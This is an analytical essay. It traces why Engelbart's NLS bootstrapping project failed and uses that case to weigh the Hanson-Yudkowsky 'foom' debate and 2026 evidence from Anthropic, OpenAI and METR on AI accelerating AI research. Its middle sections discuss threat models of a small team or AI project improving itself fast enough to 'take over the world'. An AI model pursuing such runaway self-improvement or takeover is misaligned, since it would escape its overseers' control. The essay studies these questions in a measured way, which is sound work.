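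SRI sold the system to Tymshare in 1977, and Engelbart went with it. Tymshare would not let him talk to customers. Its managers told him that if customers became involved, they would ask for changes, and the company would have to spend more and more on making them. The policy was a sensible way to protect a stable product, but it kept Engelbart from extending bootstrapping to outside users, because they could no longer tell him what to improve next.

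### Testing the explanations

There are at least five explanations for the failure. Each implies something different about what should have happened if it was the main cause.

| Main cause | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| NLS took too long to learn | People tried it and gave up, and easier tools based on similar ideas spread |
| NLS did not fit what users wanted | People showed little interest even before they tried it |
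| One organisation was doing both research and service | Users suffered from changes and neglect, and the service did better once it was separate |
| Engelbart led the laboratory badly | The system did better when other people took charge |
| The laboratory ran short of money | The trouble began after the cuts, and a better-funded version succeeded |

A lack of money does not explain why people on the ARPANET passed over NLS, because the timing does not fit. The other laboratories were lukewarm about the NIC before it opened, and Watson wrote his first memo while the staff was still growing, two years before ARPA withdrew from Engelbart's programme. More money might have given Engelbart time to correct his mistakes.

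The same timing supports the view that NLS did not fit what people wanted. Engelbart saw an early sign of this after the 1968 demonstration. In the Smithsonian Institution interview, he said he had expected a surge of interest over the following year. Visitors came and said "Wow", but he recalled that they reacted as if they had watched people levitate with equipment on their backs, which was very interesting but had nothing to do with their own future. These visitors did not give up because NLS was hard to learn, since they had never started learning it.

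The difficulty of learning NLS still mattered to people who did start using it. The World Wide Web offers some support for this, although it came twenty years later and in a very different market. The Computer History Museum notes that new users could find their way around the Web in minutes. The Web had simple links but lacked many of the features that made NLS powerful, such as links that told readers what kind of thing they led to, or several views of the same document. This much weaker version of Engelbart's idea spread much further than the original. But the Web was also free of the terminals and slow connections that had held NLS back, so ease of learning doesn't fully explain its success.

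The evidence on combining research with service is mostly Watson's testimony, but the Workshop Utility gives a rough check. Once the service had its own computer and support staff, it kept some of its customers for years, as we would expect if combining the two had been a problem. However, these customers were not the NIC's users, and they had trainers, which would also have made NLS easier to learn.

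The memos leave little doubt that many of the staff found Engelbart hard to work for. But the system did not recover under new leadership. Many people left when SRI replaced him, and Tymshare, which renamed NLS Augment, kept him away from the business and still did not make the product popular. This is weak evidence that his management was not to blame, because the laboratory was already closing when SRI removed him, and cheap personal computers soon offered an alternative. His way of working may still explain why complaints about goals and priorities went unresolved for so long.

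### The comparison with PARC

PARC looks like a natural test, since former members of Engelbart's staff took many of the same ideas there, with much more money and different managers. Fong explains in *ARPA Does Windows* that PARC's designers assumed people were more interested in getting their work done than in the computer, and wanted the machine to be as unobtrusive as possible. PARC tried to reduce the effort of learning, which Engelbart had defended. Its Alto computer, completed in 1973, had a mouse, overlapping windows and pictures that users could manipulate directly, so there was less to memorise.

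Xerox built nearly 2,000 Altos for use in government, industry and universities. But each cost more than $16,000 to make, and the commercial version, the Xerox Star of 1981, failed in the market. An easier interface and a generous budget were evidently not enough to sell a new way of working, and PARC would count as another failure if Xerox's sales were the only measure.

PARC and ARC differed in interface, funding, management and product, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. NLS users shared a large computer and worked on common documents, whereas each Alto was a computer for one person. The University of British Columbia notes describe PARC as ignoring most of Engelbart's goals for networks and collaboration in favour of simple documents that one person could produce. PARC's success could therefore owe as much to its more modest aims as to its easier interface.

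POLOS, a less famous PARC project, comes closer to a fair test because it was meant to be PARC's version of NLS. It had better funding and different managers, but according to the Computer History Museum it failed inside the company. PARC then dropped much of what Engelbart cared about most, including hypertext links and the emphasis on collaboration. The failure of POLOS is weak evidence against money and leadership as the main causes. It is a single project, and the museum doesn't explain why it failed, so the cause could have been purely technical.

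The evidence points most strongly to poor fit with what users wanted. People were indifferent to NLS before they had tried it, and the laboratory's managers later admitted that they had misread some needs. The difficulty of learning NLS probably comes next, because it put off some of those who were willing to try. The conflict between research and service made both problems worse, and unclear leadership made them harder to correct. Lack of money mattered least to the failure to spread, although it was one of the main reasons the laboratory closed. The order of the middle three causes is uncertain because each made the others worse.

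### The laboratory and its ideas

Whether the project failed also depends on whether we judge the laboratory, the software or the ideas. The laboratory was gone by the end of 1977. The software, NLS, survived under another name with a modest group of customers, then faded away. But some of the ideas spread to almost everyone who uses a computer, mostly through people who changed jobs or saw demonstrations.

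Fong traces much of the route from PARC to Apple and Microsoft. In December 1979, PARC showed the Alto to Steve Jobs and about a dozen of Apple's managers and programmers, who then redesigned the computer they were working on and gave it a mouse. About fifteen people from PARC eventually moved to Apple. In 1981 Charles Simonyi, who had helped write the Alto's first word processor, went to Microsoft to spread what he called the "PARC virus". Apple's first computer in this style, the Lisa, failed commercially, but its interface went into the Macintosh in 1984. Each of these companies could discard the parts of the earlier systems it did not want.

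The people who adopted Engelbart's ideas discarded much of his system. They kept the mouse, which reached billions of people, but dropped the keyset. Personal screens and keyboards also spread, but for about twenty years most were attached to computers that weren't connected to anyone else's. The Computer History Museum observes that Engelbart's influence has so far been largely the inverse of what he thought important.

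Shared documents and recorded discussions are of little use until a person's colleagues use them too, whereas a mouse is useful to the first person who buys one. Engelbart made a similar point when he wrote that teleconferencing was far more valuable to people who already did most of their work online. The collaborative part of NLS therefore needed a whole group to change its habits at about the same time, but the people Engelbart was trying to persuade mostly wanted a library.

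Engelbart had wanted each wider circle of users to help improve the system for the next, but this stopped soon after the first circle, so his own bootstrapping loop failed. Computing as a whole continued to improve. PARC built on the tools and skills that his staff had developed, and Apple and Microsoft built on PARC's, but these organisations had other aims, and Engelbart had almost no say in their work.

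## Does Engelbart's case count against rapid AI self-improvement?

Engelbart had a skilled team, a head start of several years and a deliberate plan for using tools to build better tools, but his laboratory did not take off. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked why anyone should expect more from a small group of self-improving AI systems, and Yudkowsky replied. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts on this and related questions. They use "foom" to mean an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly. Only a few of the posts are about Engelbart, but they set out clearly what his case might imply for AI.

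### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson started on 12 November with tools in general. One type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form a circle, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and the links are strong, all the tools may improve together unusually fast, in what Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out. By his count, no more than three in human history lasted long enough and had a large enough effect to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

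He then asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. It has found a promising set of tools that aid one another, and it plans to spend millions on pushing them through such a storm. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. It intends to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries, which Hanson called taking over the world. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

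The next day Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closest to trying it of anyone he knew of. Engelbart had understood very early that computer tools were especially good at improving one another. He knew in some detail what they would look like, and led a team that built them for many years. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart had never suggested his team might take over the world, but the conditions looked ideal for a takeoff, and Hanson asked what odds would have been reasonable.

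In *Friendly Teams*, posted on 15 November, Hanson gave his own answer: Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better after seeing a demonstration of modern software, because effective tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as the key ideas, and those insights usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He could not recall any small team that had suddenly become powerful by improving its own tools. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, the same plan would be reasonable for a small team of AI minds.

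The point about small insights fits what happened to NLS. Its designers learned too late what people on the ARPANET needed, and some of the insights they lacked could only have come from those people. Hanson's remark about productivity has less support, since nobody measured how fast the staff improved their tools. The comparison with UberTool is also loose, because UberTool would close itself off until it was ready to dominate, whereas Engelbart volunteered to serve the whole network in 1967, before most people had heard of NLS.

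### Yudkowsky's reply

In a comment on 16 November, Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list of factors that help one competitor get far ahead of the others. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought that this, along with the advantage that early winners carry into later rounds, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AI systems would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

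Yudkowsky gave his full answer on 26 November in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". His first reaction to the example had been "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took it more seriously after reading the opening parts of the 1962 report, because a machine that makes its users smarter is a more plausible starting point for a takeoff than a pointing device. But he thought Engelbart had made two mistakes.

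The more important mistake was to underestimate how much thinking is unconscious. People are aware of the words and symbols they handle, but not of the brain processes that produce a good sentence or a good argument. Engelbart could make it easier to move a paragraph, but he could not change those processes. According to Yudkowsky, inventing the next tool also depends mostly on them.

Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had pictured everyone using computers as someone of Engelbart's intelligence would, and that no software had yet turned an average person into an Engelbart. His example of what ordinary organisations produce was the unimpressive shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which took more than a year and input from 43 people. This argument helps explain why NLS would disappoint a wider public, but it applies less to the loop inside ARC, where the users were specialists who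 spent all day with the system.

Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's loop to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. The compiler can speed up its own code, but this doesn't make it any better at finding improvements, so the gain comes only once. A different compiler might use the time it saved to search for further improvements, but in Yudkowsky's invented example, the total speedup rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never gets past 25%.

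Hanson had already objected to Yudkowsky's estimate that having a computer gave an advantage of about 10%. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he was interested only in the part of the gain that people could reinvest in making better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

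Yudkowsky may well be right about the mouse, but it is a poor example of what ARC reinvested. Tree Meta and the program librarian directly helped ARC improve its tools. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "reading heavily between the lines" of one report, and he had read only part of it. The report's later recommendations give Engelbart's reasons for starting with programmers, which are the strongest part of his case that gains would feed back.

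However, the programming tools don't refute Yudkowsky's argument. A programmer with a better compiler still has to decide what the program should do. If the staff spent most of their time on such decisions, Yudkowsky's argument would still hold, but no record of how they divided their time is available.

### How much feedback is enough?

Much of the disagreement is about the size of k, the feedback factor from one round to the next. Suppose that the first round produces a gain of g and that k stays the same. The second round then adds kg, the third adds k²g, and so on, so the total is

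S = g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

Multiplying everything by k gives kS = kg + k²g + k³g + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from the line above leaves S − kS = g, and therefore

S = g/(1 − k), provided that k is below 1.

The table applies this to a first gain of 20%, with every gain measured against the original level of productivity.

| k | Added by the first three rounds | Total after three rounds | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
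|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20%, 2%, 0.2% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20%, 10%, 5% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20%, 18%, 16% | 54% | 130% | 200% |
| 1.0 | 20%, 20%, 20% | 60% | 200% | No limit |
| 1.2 | 20%, 24%, 29% | 73% | 519% | No limit |

When k is 1 or more, the sum grows for as long as the rounds continue. In practice, the rounds continue until something they depend on runs out, such as money, computing power or useful ideas. The compiler in Yudkowsky's example has a k of 0.2, so its gains stop at 25%.

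The formula leaves out time. A loop with a k of 1.2 and ten-year rounds would take a century to reach the 519% in the table, and most people would call that ordinary technological progress. With one-week rounds, it would take ten weeks. Rapid self-improvement therefore requires short rounds as well as a high k.

It is also hard to tell from the early rounds where the process is heading. After three rounds, a loop whose gains will eventually level off at 200% has gained 54%, and one that will never stop has gained 60%. ARC's staff and computers changed so much that nobody could have detected a difference that small. The laboratory's history makes a high k with short rounds very unlikely, but it is compatible with a k of 0.1, 0.5 or even 0.9.

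There is also no strong reason to expect k to stay constant. In another example, Yudkowsky imagined a 50% boost that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%, so k falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The total boost is 61%. If the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people working on the same problems, that boost raises a team's output from 0.1% of everyone else's to about 0.16%.

### Two reasons to expect a small k

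Yudkowsky also used invented numbers to illustrate the effect of the hidden thinking. Suppose Engelbart expected his system to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing comes from struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. If the typewriter wasted ten minutes of every hour, eliminating that waste would let the writer do an hour's work in fifty minutes, a gain of about 20%. If it wasted only one minute, the gain would be a little under 2%.

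He concluded that k was "way less than 1", but a smaller first gain alone doesn't show this, because k is the ratio of each round's gain to the one before. k would be lower if the same hidden thinking also dominated the work of inventing new tools, because the reduction would then apply again in each round. An expected k of 0.5 would become 0.05. With a first gain of 2%, the eventual total would be about 2.1%, compared with the 40% Engelbart would have expected on these assumptions.

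Engelbart expected his imaginary writing machine to lead to later changes in method, which a count of the minutes lost to the typewriter leaves out. He never forecast a gain of 20%, and he did not expect most of the benefit to come from easier typing. He wanted his research to find out whether the changes in method would be large, and neither his figures nor Yudkowsky's are enough to settle that.

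The other discount is for progress that comes from outside the team. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a lump of uranium in which only 1% of the atoms can take part in the chain reaction. The discount multiplies k by the share of progress the team makes itself. To reach 1 overall, a team that makes half of its progress would need a k of 2 in its own work, and a team that makes 1% would need a k of 100.

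The 1% is also invented, but the discount clearly applied to ARC, which bought its computers and depended on other people for its network. In a post the next day, Yudkowsky pointed out that someone in Engelbart's position still has to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and cannot improve either. He added that Engelbart could not have gone foom even with his own chips and power, because using computers to make computers did not give a large enough advantage to keep k above 1.

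A team that makes little of its own progress can also give its tools to the people who make the rest. Yudkowsky wrote that UberTool could give its own people a 10% boost or sell its product and give lots of people a 10% boost. He treated selling as a defeat for UberTool because it would not put the company far ahead of the world. Engelbart, however, planned to share his tools. If outside users had joined the loop, much less of the progress would have come from outside it, so when NLS failed to spread, the loop failed as well as the product.

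### Did the loop succeed somewhere else?

Some readers of the 2008 posts thought the debate wrongly assumed that Engelbart's loop had failed, when Hanson had just looked for it on too small a scale. Computers did become tools that improve one another, since engineers need existing chips to design modern ones. They also spread across the world, though mostly through people other than Engelbart. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Advisor Doug Engelbart (1925-2013) will be greatly missed* quotes a *New York Times* obituary that credits his inventions with becoming the basis for both the internet and the personal computer.

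Yudkowsky half agreed, writing that computer mice did take over the world, but in a "broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth. Engelbart seems to have agreed even less. Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* reports that when asked in 2010 how much of his ideas had been implemented, he answered, half-jokingly, "3.6%".

It is hard to infer k from the growth of computing, because the industry also kept adding people and money. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a finding by Bloom and colleagues that research effort was rising while research productivity fell in many industries, products and firms. Progress can still speed up if more people work in parallel and share what they learn. Society may therefore have had something like Engelbart's loop for decades without each round producing more improvement per unit of effort than the last.

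If this reading is correct, it gives some support to the idea of an improvement loop in AI, but very little to the idea of a rapid one. The computing loop passed through companies, factories and hundreds of millions of users, and each round took years. Someone who expects AI to be much faster has to explain which of those slow steps would disappear.

Another reading is that the loop failed because Engelbart's followers built only half of it, the tool system, and not the human system, which was his term for the methods, training and organisation. Eugene Kim, who began working with Engelbart in 2000, discusses this in his 2018 essay *Doug Engelbart, Human Systems, Tribes, and Collective Wisdom*. Kim quotes a complaint on Twitter that 99% of the work by the "Engelbart tribe" had gone into the tools. The figure is rhetorical, but Kim agrees with the complaint, though he says it depends on who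 counts as a member of the tribe, since many people who design group processes, including Kim, regard Engelbart as a mentor or an inspiration.

Kim thinks wikis, and Wikipedia in particular, are the best example of tools and human practices that did evolve together. Our technology for storing and sharing information has improved enormously since 1968, and he suggests judging how the rest of society has done by whether our collective memory has improved too. He guesses that it has not, and says the tools may even overwhelm people.

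ARC did work on its human half, for example with the compulsory Journal and the PODs, so "undeveloped" is fairer than "neglected". The problem with this reading is that supporters of almost any failed project can say that its unfinished part would have made the difference. Engelbart's supporters would have a better argument if they could point to a group that worked as hard on its methods as on its tools and then kept getting faster at improving both. Wikipedia gave people a new ability, as Kim says, but that doesn't show whether its editors also became faster at improving wikis.

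If the human side of Engelbart's bootstrapping was what held it back, AI systems might avoid the problem to the extent that they do the research themselves. The people who direct and check them would still have to change how they work.

### What can one failure show?

A failure counts against a theory only if the theory made success likely. Hanson's theory predicts that Engelbart would fail because his team was too small to generate all the insights it needed. Yudkowsky's theory also predicts failure, because people still had to do the thinking. Engelbart's failure gives us almost no reason to prefer one theory to the other, or to change our minds about AI systems that can do the thinking.

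The case does count against a bolder claim, that a small and able team with the right tools will usually pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The higher the success rate the claim predicts, the more one failure counts against it. If someone thinks it equally likely that nine in ten such teams would pull far ahead and that none would, seeing one fail should lower their confidence in the first view from 50% to about 9%. If the first view were instead that one in five would, their confidence should fall only to about 44%.

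Hanson picked Engelbart because he looked like the best candidate, so Engelbart's failure is stronger evidence than the failure of a laboratory picked at random. But ARC had trouble with its funding, leadership and outside users, which could have stopped even a loop with a high k. Hanson also could not think of any small team that had succeeded in this way, which carries more weight than the one example. That observation covers only teams of people, though, and Yudkowsky claims that a mind able to improve itself would be different.

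Yudkowsky's explanation has its own weakness, because he produced it after he knew the result. One way to test it is to look at a system that was more recursive than ARC, such as EURISKO, which he had discussed in the same debate. EURISKO was an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It solved problems using rules of thumb, and it could change those rules, including the ones it used to find new rules. Yet its progress stalled, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people go straight to promising ideas. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation.

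EURISKO shows that a program can work on its own rules and still have a k below 1. So "insufficiently recursive" only partly explains such a failure, because the system must also be good at the work it takes over. This added condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody has said in advance how much insight the system would need.

Both men were also asking whether one group could get far ahead of everyone else. A whole industry could improve very quickly without this happening if companies copied one another's advances or bought one another's systems. Hanson thought such leaks had kept the winners of the farming and industrial revolutions from dominating as completely as the first form of life did. His argument is evidence against a takeover by one AI project, but much weaker evidence against rapid improvement in AI as a whole.

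Hanson and Yudkowsky kept arguing about foom, including in a live debate in 2011 and in Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the feedback factor, but neither is known to have revised his view of Engelbart. In *Foom update* (2022), Hanson returned to the wider question by considering how people have controlled tools, machines, firms and nations in the past. Yudkowsky has since said that AI based on deep learning advanced much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. Much of that advance came from larger training runs rather than from AI systems redesigning themselves, so it does not settle whether either was right about Engelbart.

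### Which of the conditions do AI laboratories meet?

AI companies meet the condition that Engelbart met, since they use their own tools to do their own work. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison discussed a chart from an OpenAI report in which daily spending on AI agents per researcher rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August (Willison, 2026). He guessed that the steepest part of the rise began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led directly to more use of AI in research. But spending, like the count of Journal entries at ARC, doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

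The biggest difference from Engelbart's case is that the new tools can do some of the thinking. NLS could help a programmer edit a description of a command, but it could not suggest a better command. An AI agent can propose an experiment, write the code and interpret the result. The less of the research people still have to do, the more this weakens Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting Engelbart to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that greater AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement, because each cycle must also add to the capacity for further improvement. The AI companies do not claim to have reached that point. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote this year that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement, though it "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

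The condition about outside progress is only partly met. AI companies still rely on other firms' chip factories and power stations, as Engelbart did. But a leading AI company probably makes a much larger share of the progress it depends on than ARC did, since it trains its own models and develops many of its own methods. Even so, if that share were one half, the company would need a k of 2 in its own work to sustain the loop without outside help.

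Hanson's condition of a large community is the hardest to judge, because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists division of labour and specialisation among AI agents as one way AI could improve itself. Thousands of agents could try thousands of small changes, which resembles the work Hanson said a small team could not do. However, copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, whereas Hanson's community includes users with different jobs and different complaints. AI companies hear from such users because they sell their products, but this also gives competitors access to the tools.

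Size also helps because a large firm spends no more than a small one to find a new way to raise productivity but can apply it to more work, as a reader's comment under *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* pointed out. At ARC, a new tool could help only a few dozen people, each of whom had to learn it. A company can give an improved method to all of its AI agents at once, so it gains more from research into better methods.

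The remaining condition is that the gains continue from one round to the next. *From Grind to Grasp* offers a definition that would make this measurable. A system produces positive "recursive gain" if it helps make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next. A larger improvement from the same resources corresponds to a k above 1. If the improvement is only comparable, k stays near 1 but each round takes less work.

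ARC's move to the PDP-10 might have qualified as one step in such a sequence if anyone had recorded how much work it took. An AI company could record the work that goes into every new model. It would need to separate the previous model's contribution from that of extra staff and computing power. It would also need data from more than two or three generations, because over so few it is hard to tell whether the loop is about to level off.

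## How much of AI research still waits for people?

AI agents can do some of the thinking that NLS left to people, but even a small amount of work that still needs people can limit the whole process.

### What a small human share does to the total

Suppose a research project used to take a person 100 hours. AI agents take over 90 of those hours and work 50 times as fast, so they finish in 1.8 hours, while a person still has to do the other 10. The project now takes 11.8 hours, which makes it about 8.5 times as fast, a long way short of 50. If h is the human share, meaning the fraction of the original time that people must still supply, and agents do the rest s times as fast, then

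overall speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/h. With a human share of 10%, the limit is a tenfold speed-up, however fast the agents are. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

Someone usually also has to check the agents' work. The table adds 15 hours of checking to the same invented project and shows two attempts to make up the lost time.

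| | Hours people spend | Hours agents spend | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 10 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| 15 hours of checking | 25 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| The same, with agents twice as fast | 25 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| The same, with checking time halved | 17.5 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

A company in this position would gain far more from making the agents' work easier to check than from making the agents faster.

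The formula assumes that the person waits while the agents work. A researcher can turn to another project in the meantime, but this helps only a little, because each project still needs 25 hours of that person's time. One researcher can therefore finish at most four times as many projects as before. The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. When code takes almost no time to write, a team may write much more of it and run experiments to answer questions that it used to think through. If experiments are a good substitute for thinking, the team can get past the ceiling.

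### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Public benchmarks cannot establish how much of AI research people still do. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up AI development. In September 2026 it published some of that evidence, a prototype index of how much of Anthropic's research and development Claude does.

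The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that AL4 made up under 1% of its work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

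Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate work from internal records, including Slack messages. A model that reads messages about a task may misjudge who did what, and Claude was in effect rating its own work. But *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the starting point as 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise took place in about five months. Ordinary rating errors would not produce such a large rise unless staff had also changed how they wrote about their work.

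People still supervise the 26% of the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic's index doesn't measure how much time they save on the rest. To see how much this matters, suppose the percentages refer to the hours the work would once have taken, and ignore the time the agents need. Suppose also that supervising the work Claude leads takes people 10% of the time that work once took, and that they save no time on the 10% of the work where AI plays a smaller part. People and Claude collaborate on the remaining 64%. If collaboration saves people a fifth of their time, they still supply about 64% of the total original hours, and research can go at most 1.6 times as fast. If it saves them four-fifths, they supply about 25%, and research can go at most 3.9 times as fast. Both results are compatible with the index.

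### How often do researchers step in?

In *Research acceleration* (2026), the report whose spending chart Willison discussed, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had run for less time than the people worked. Like the spending figures, this ratio measures only how much researchers used the agents.

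The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

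OpenAI counted the interventions but did not report how long they took, which determines the human share of the work time. Suppose a researcher steps in twice during a six-hour task, for ten minutes each time. The human share is 20 minutes out of 360, so the ceiling on the speed-up is 18 times. If the researcher also spends 70 minutes working out what the agent has done, human time rises to 90 minutes, a quarter of the task, and the ceiling falls to 4 times.

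Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, expects AI to progress very quickly but doubts that it will run away. He noted that even on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated that they could succeed unaided 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the whole period. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolated about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length he found for real research.

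Fully automated research would require an agent to complete many such tasks in a row. If an agent has an 86% chance of finishing each short task, and any failure ends the project, its chance of finishing ten in a row is 0.86^10, or about 22%. This calculation is too pessimistic because a real agent can notice some of its mistakes and try again, but a success rate that sounds high may still be too low for a long project.

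Naam acknowledged that he was not comparing like with like. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request and explain the rest along the way. A researcher may also step in after changing their mind, which doesn't mean the agent failed. And agents can improve at tasks where they get some help without improving at tasks they do alone, which would reconcile OpenAI's rising success rates with Naam's flat ones. The data also end in July, before the steep rise in spending on agents that Willison linked to a newer model. Naam makes a good case that benchmarks exaggerate how long agents can work alone at OpenAI. But his 15-minute figure is a poor guide to how much human time each task needs, because an agent that needs one sentence of advice in six hours fails his test.

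In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents something closer to whole projects: two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers who already have their own answer to a question may judge other answers too harshly, though they are also unusually well placed to see what is wrong with them.

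### Timing developers with and without AI

None of these figures measures how long the work would have taken without AI. METR measured this in a randomised trial in 2025. IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes the method. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each listed tasks from their normal work, ranging from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

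Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study could not yet explain the gap. As a partial explanation, one participant, Quentin Anthony, compared the model to a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything, which is more fun to keep pressing than the work is to do by hand. He also blamed the distractions of social media.

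The models are now several generations old, and the developers already knew their projects well, so AI had less to add. The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence about AI research in 2026. The mistaken self-assessments are a more lasting problem because much of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR started a second experiment to see how the effect was changing, but could not complete it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not do the tasks that required working without it. METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. Bowley was correcting posts that said the follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost.

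Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but participants in the first trial also thought well of tools that were slowing them down. If developers choose which tasks to submit and hold back those on which AI helps most, its effect will look smaller than it is. In its February update, METR (2026) considered shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules. It also planned to observe developers at work and use questionnaires.

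In May, METR (2026) published the results of a questionnaire. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the tools made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. On one question about value, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, and gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of all of them. The trial provides another reason, because respondents estimated a gain for March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that slowed the 16 developers down, was new. Both results could still be right, since the respondents were different people doing different work. The trend may be more reliable than the levels if people overestimate by about the same factor each year.

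### From faster researchers to faster research

If AI makes researchers much faster at coding, the effect on their research depends on how much of their work is coding. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in its code output. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much more productive this would make Anthropic's researchers, assuming they spent half their time coding before the rise.

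In the strictest case, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. The human share would then be 50%, so neither the research nor the useful code could more than double, and most of the eightfold increase would have contributed nothing.

Kwa's calculation uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic model in which inputs can partly replace each other, so more code can make up for some of the other work. If coding used to take a share β of the time, and code output rises by a factor of M while people do as much other work as before, productivity rises by a factor of M^β. If β is one half and M is 8, that factor is √8, or about 2.8. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the factor was between 2.3 and 2.7.

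Eight is probably too high a value for M. As Kwa observed, AI may use more than twice as much code as a person to do the same job. If it used exactly twice as much, M would be 4 and the productivity gain would be 2. People may also ask for code that is barely worth having because it is now so easy to get. In the online discussion of the note, someone observed that a team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa warned that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. He added that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

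Later in the year, METR reviewed some of Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside examination so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

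METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But employees told METR that AI still advanced research mainly by assisting people, rather than by making contributions entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that this would change soon.

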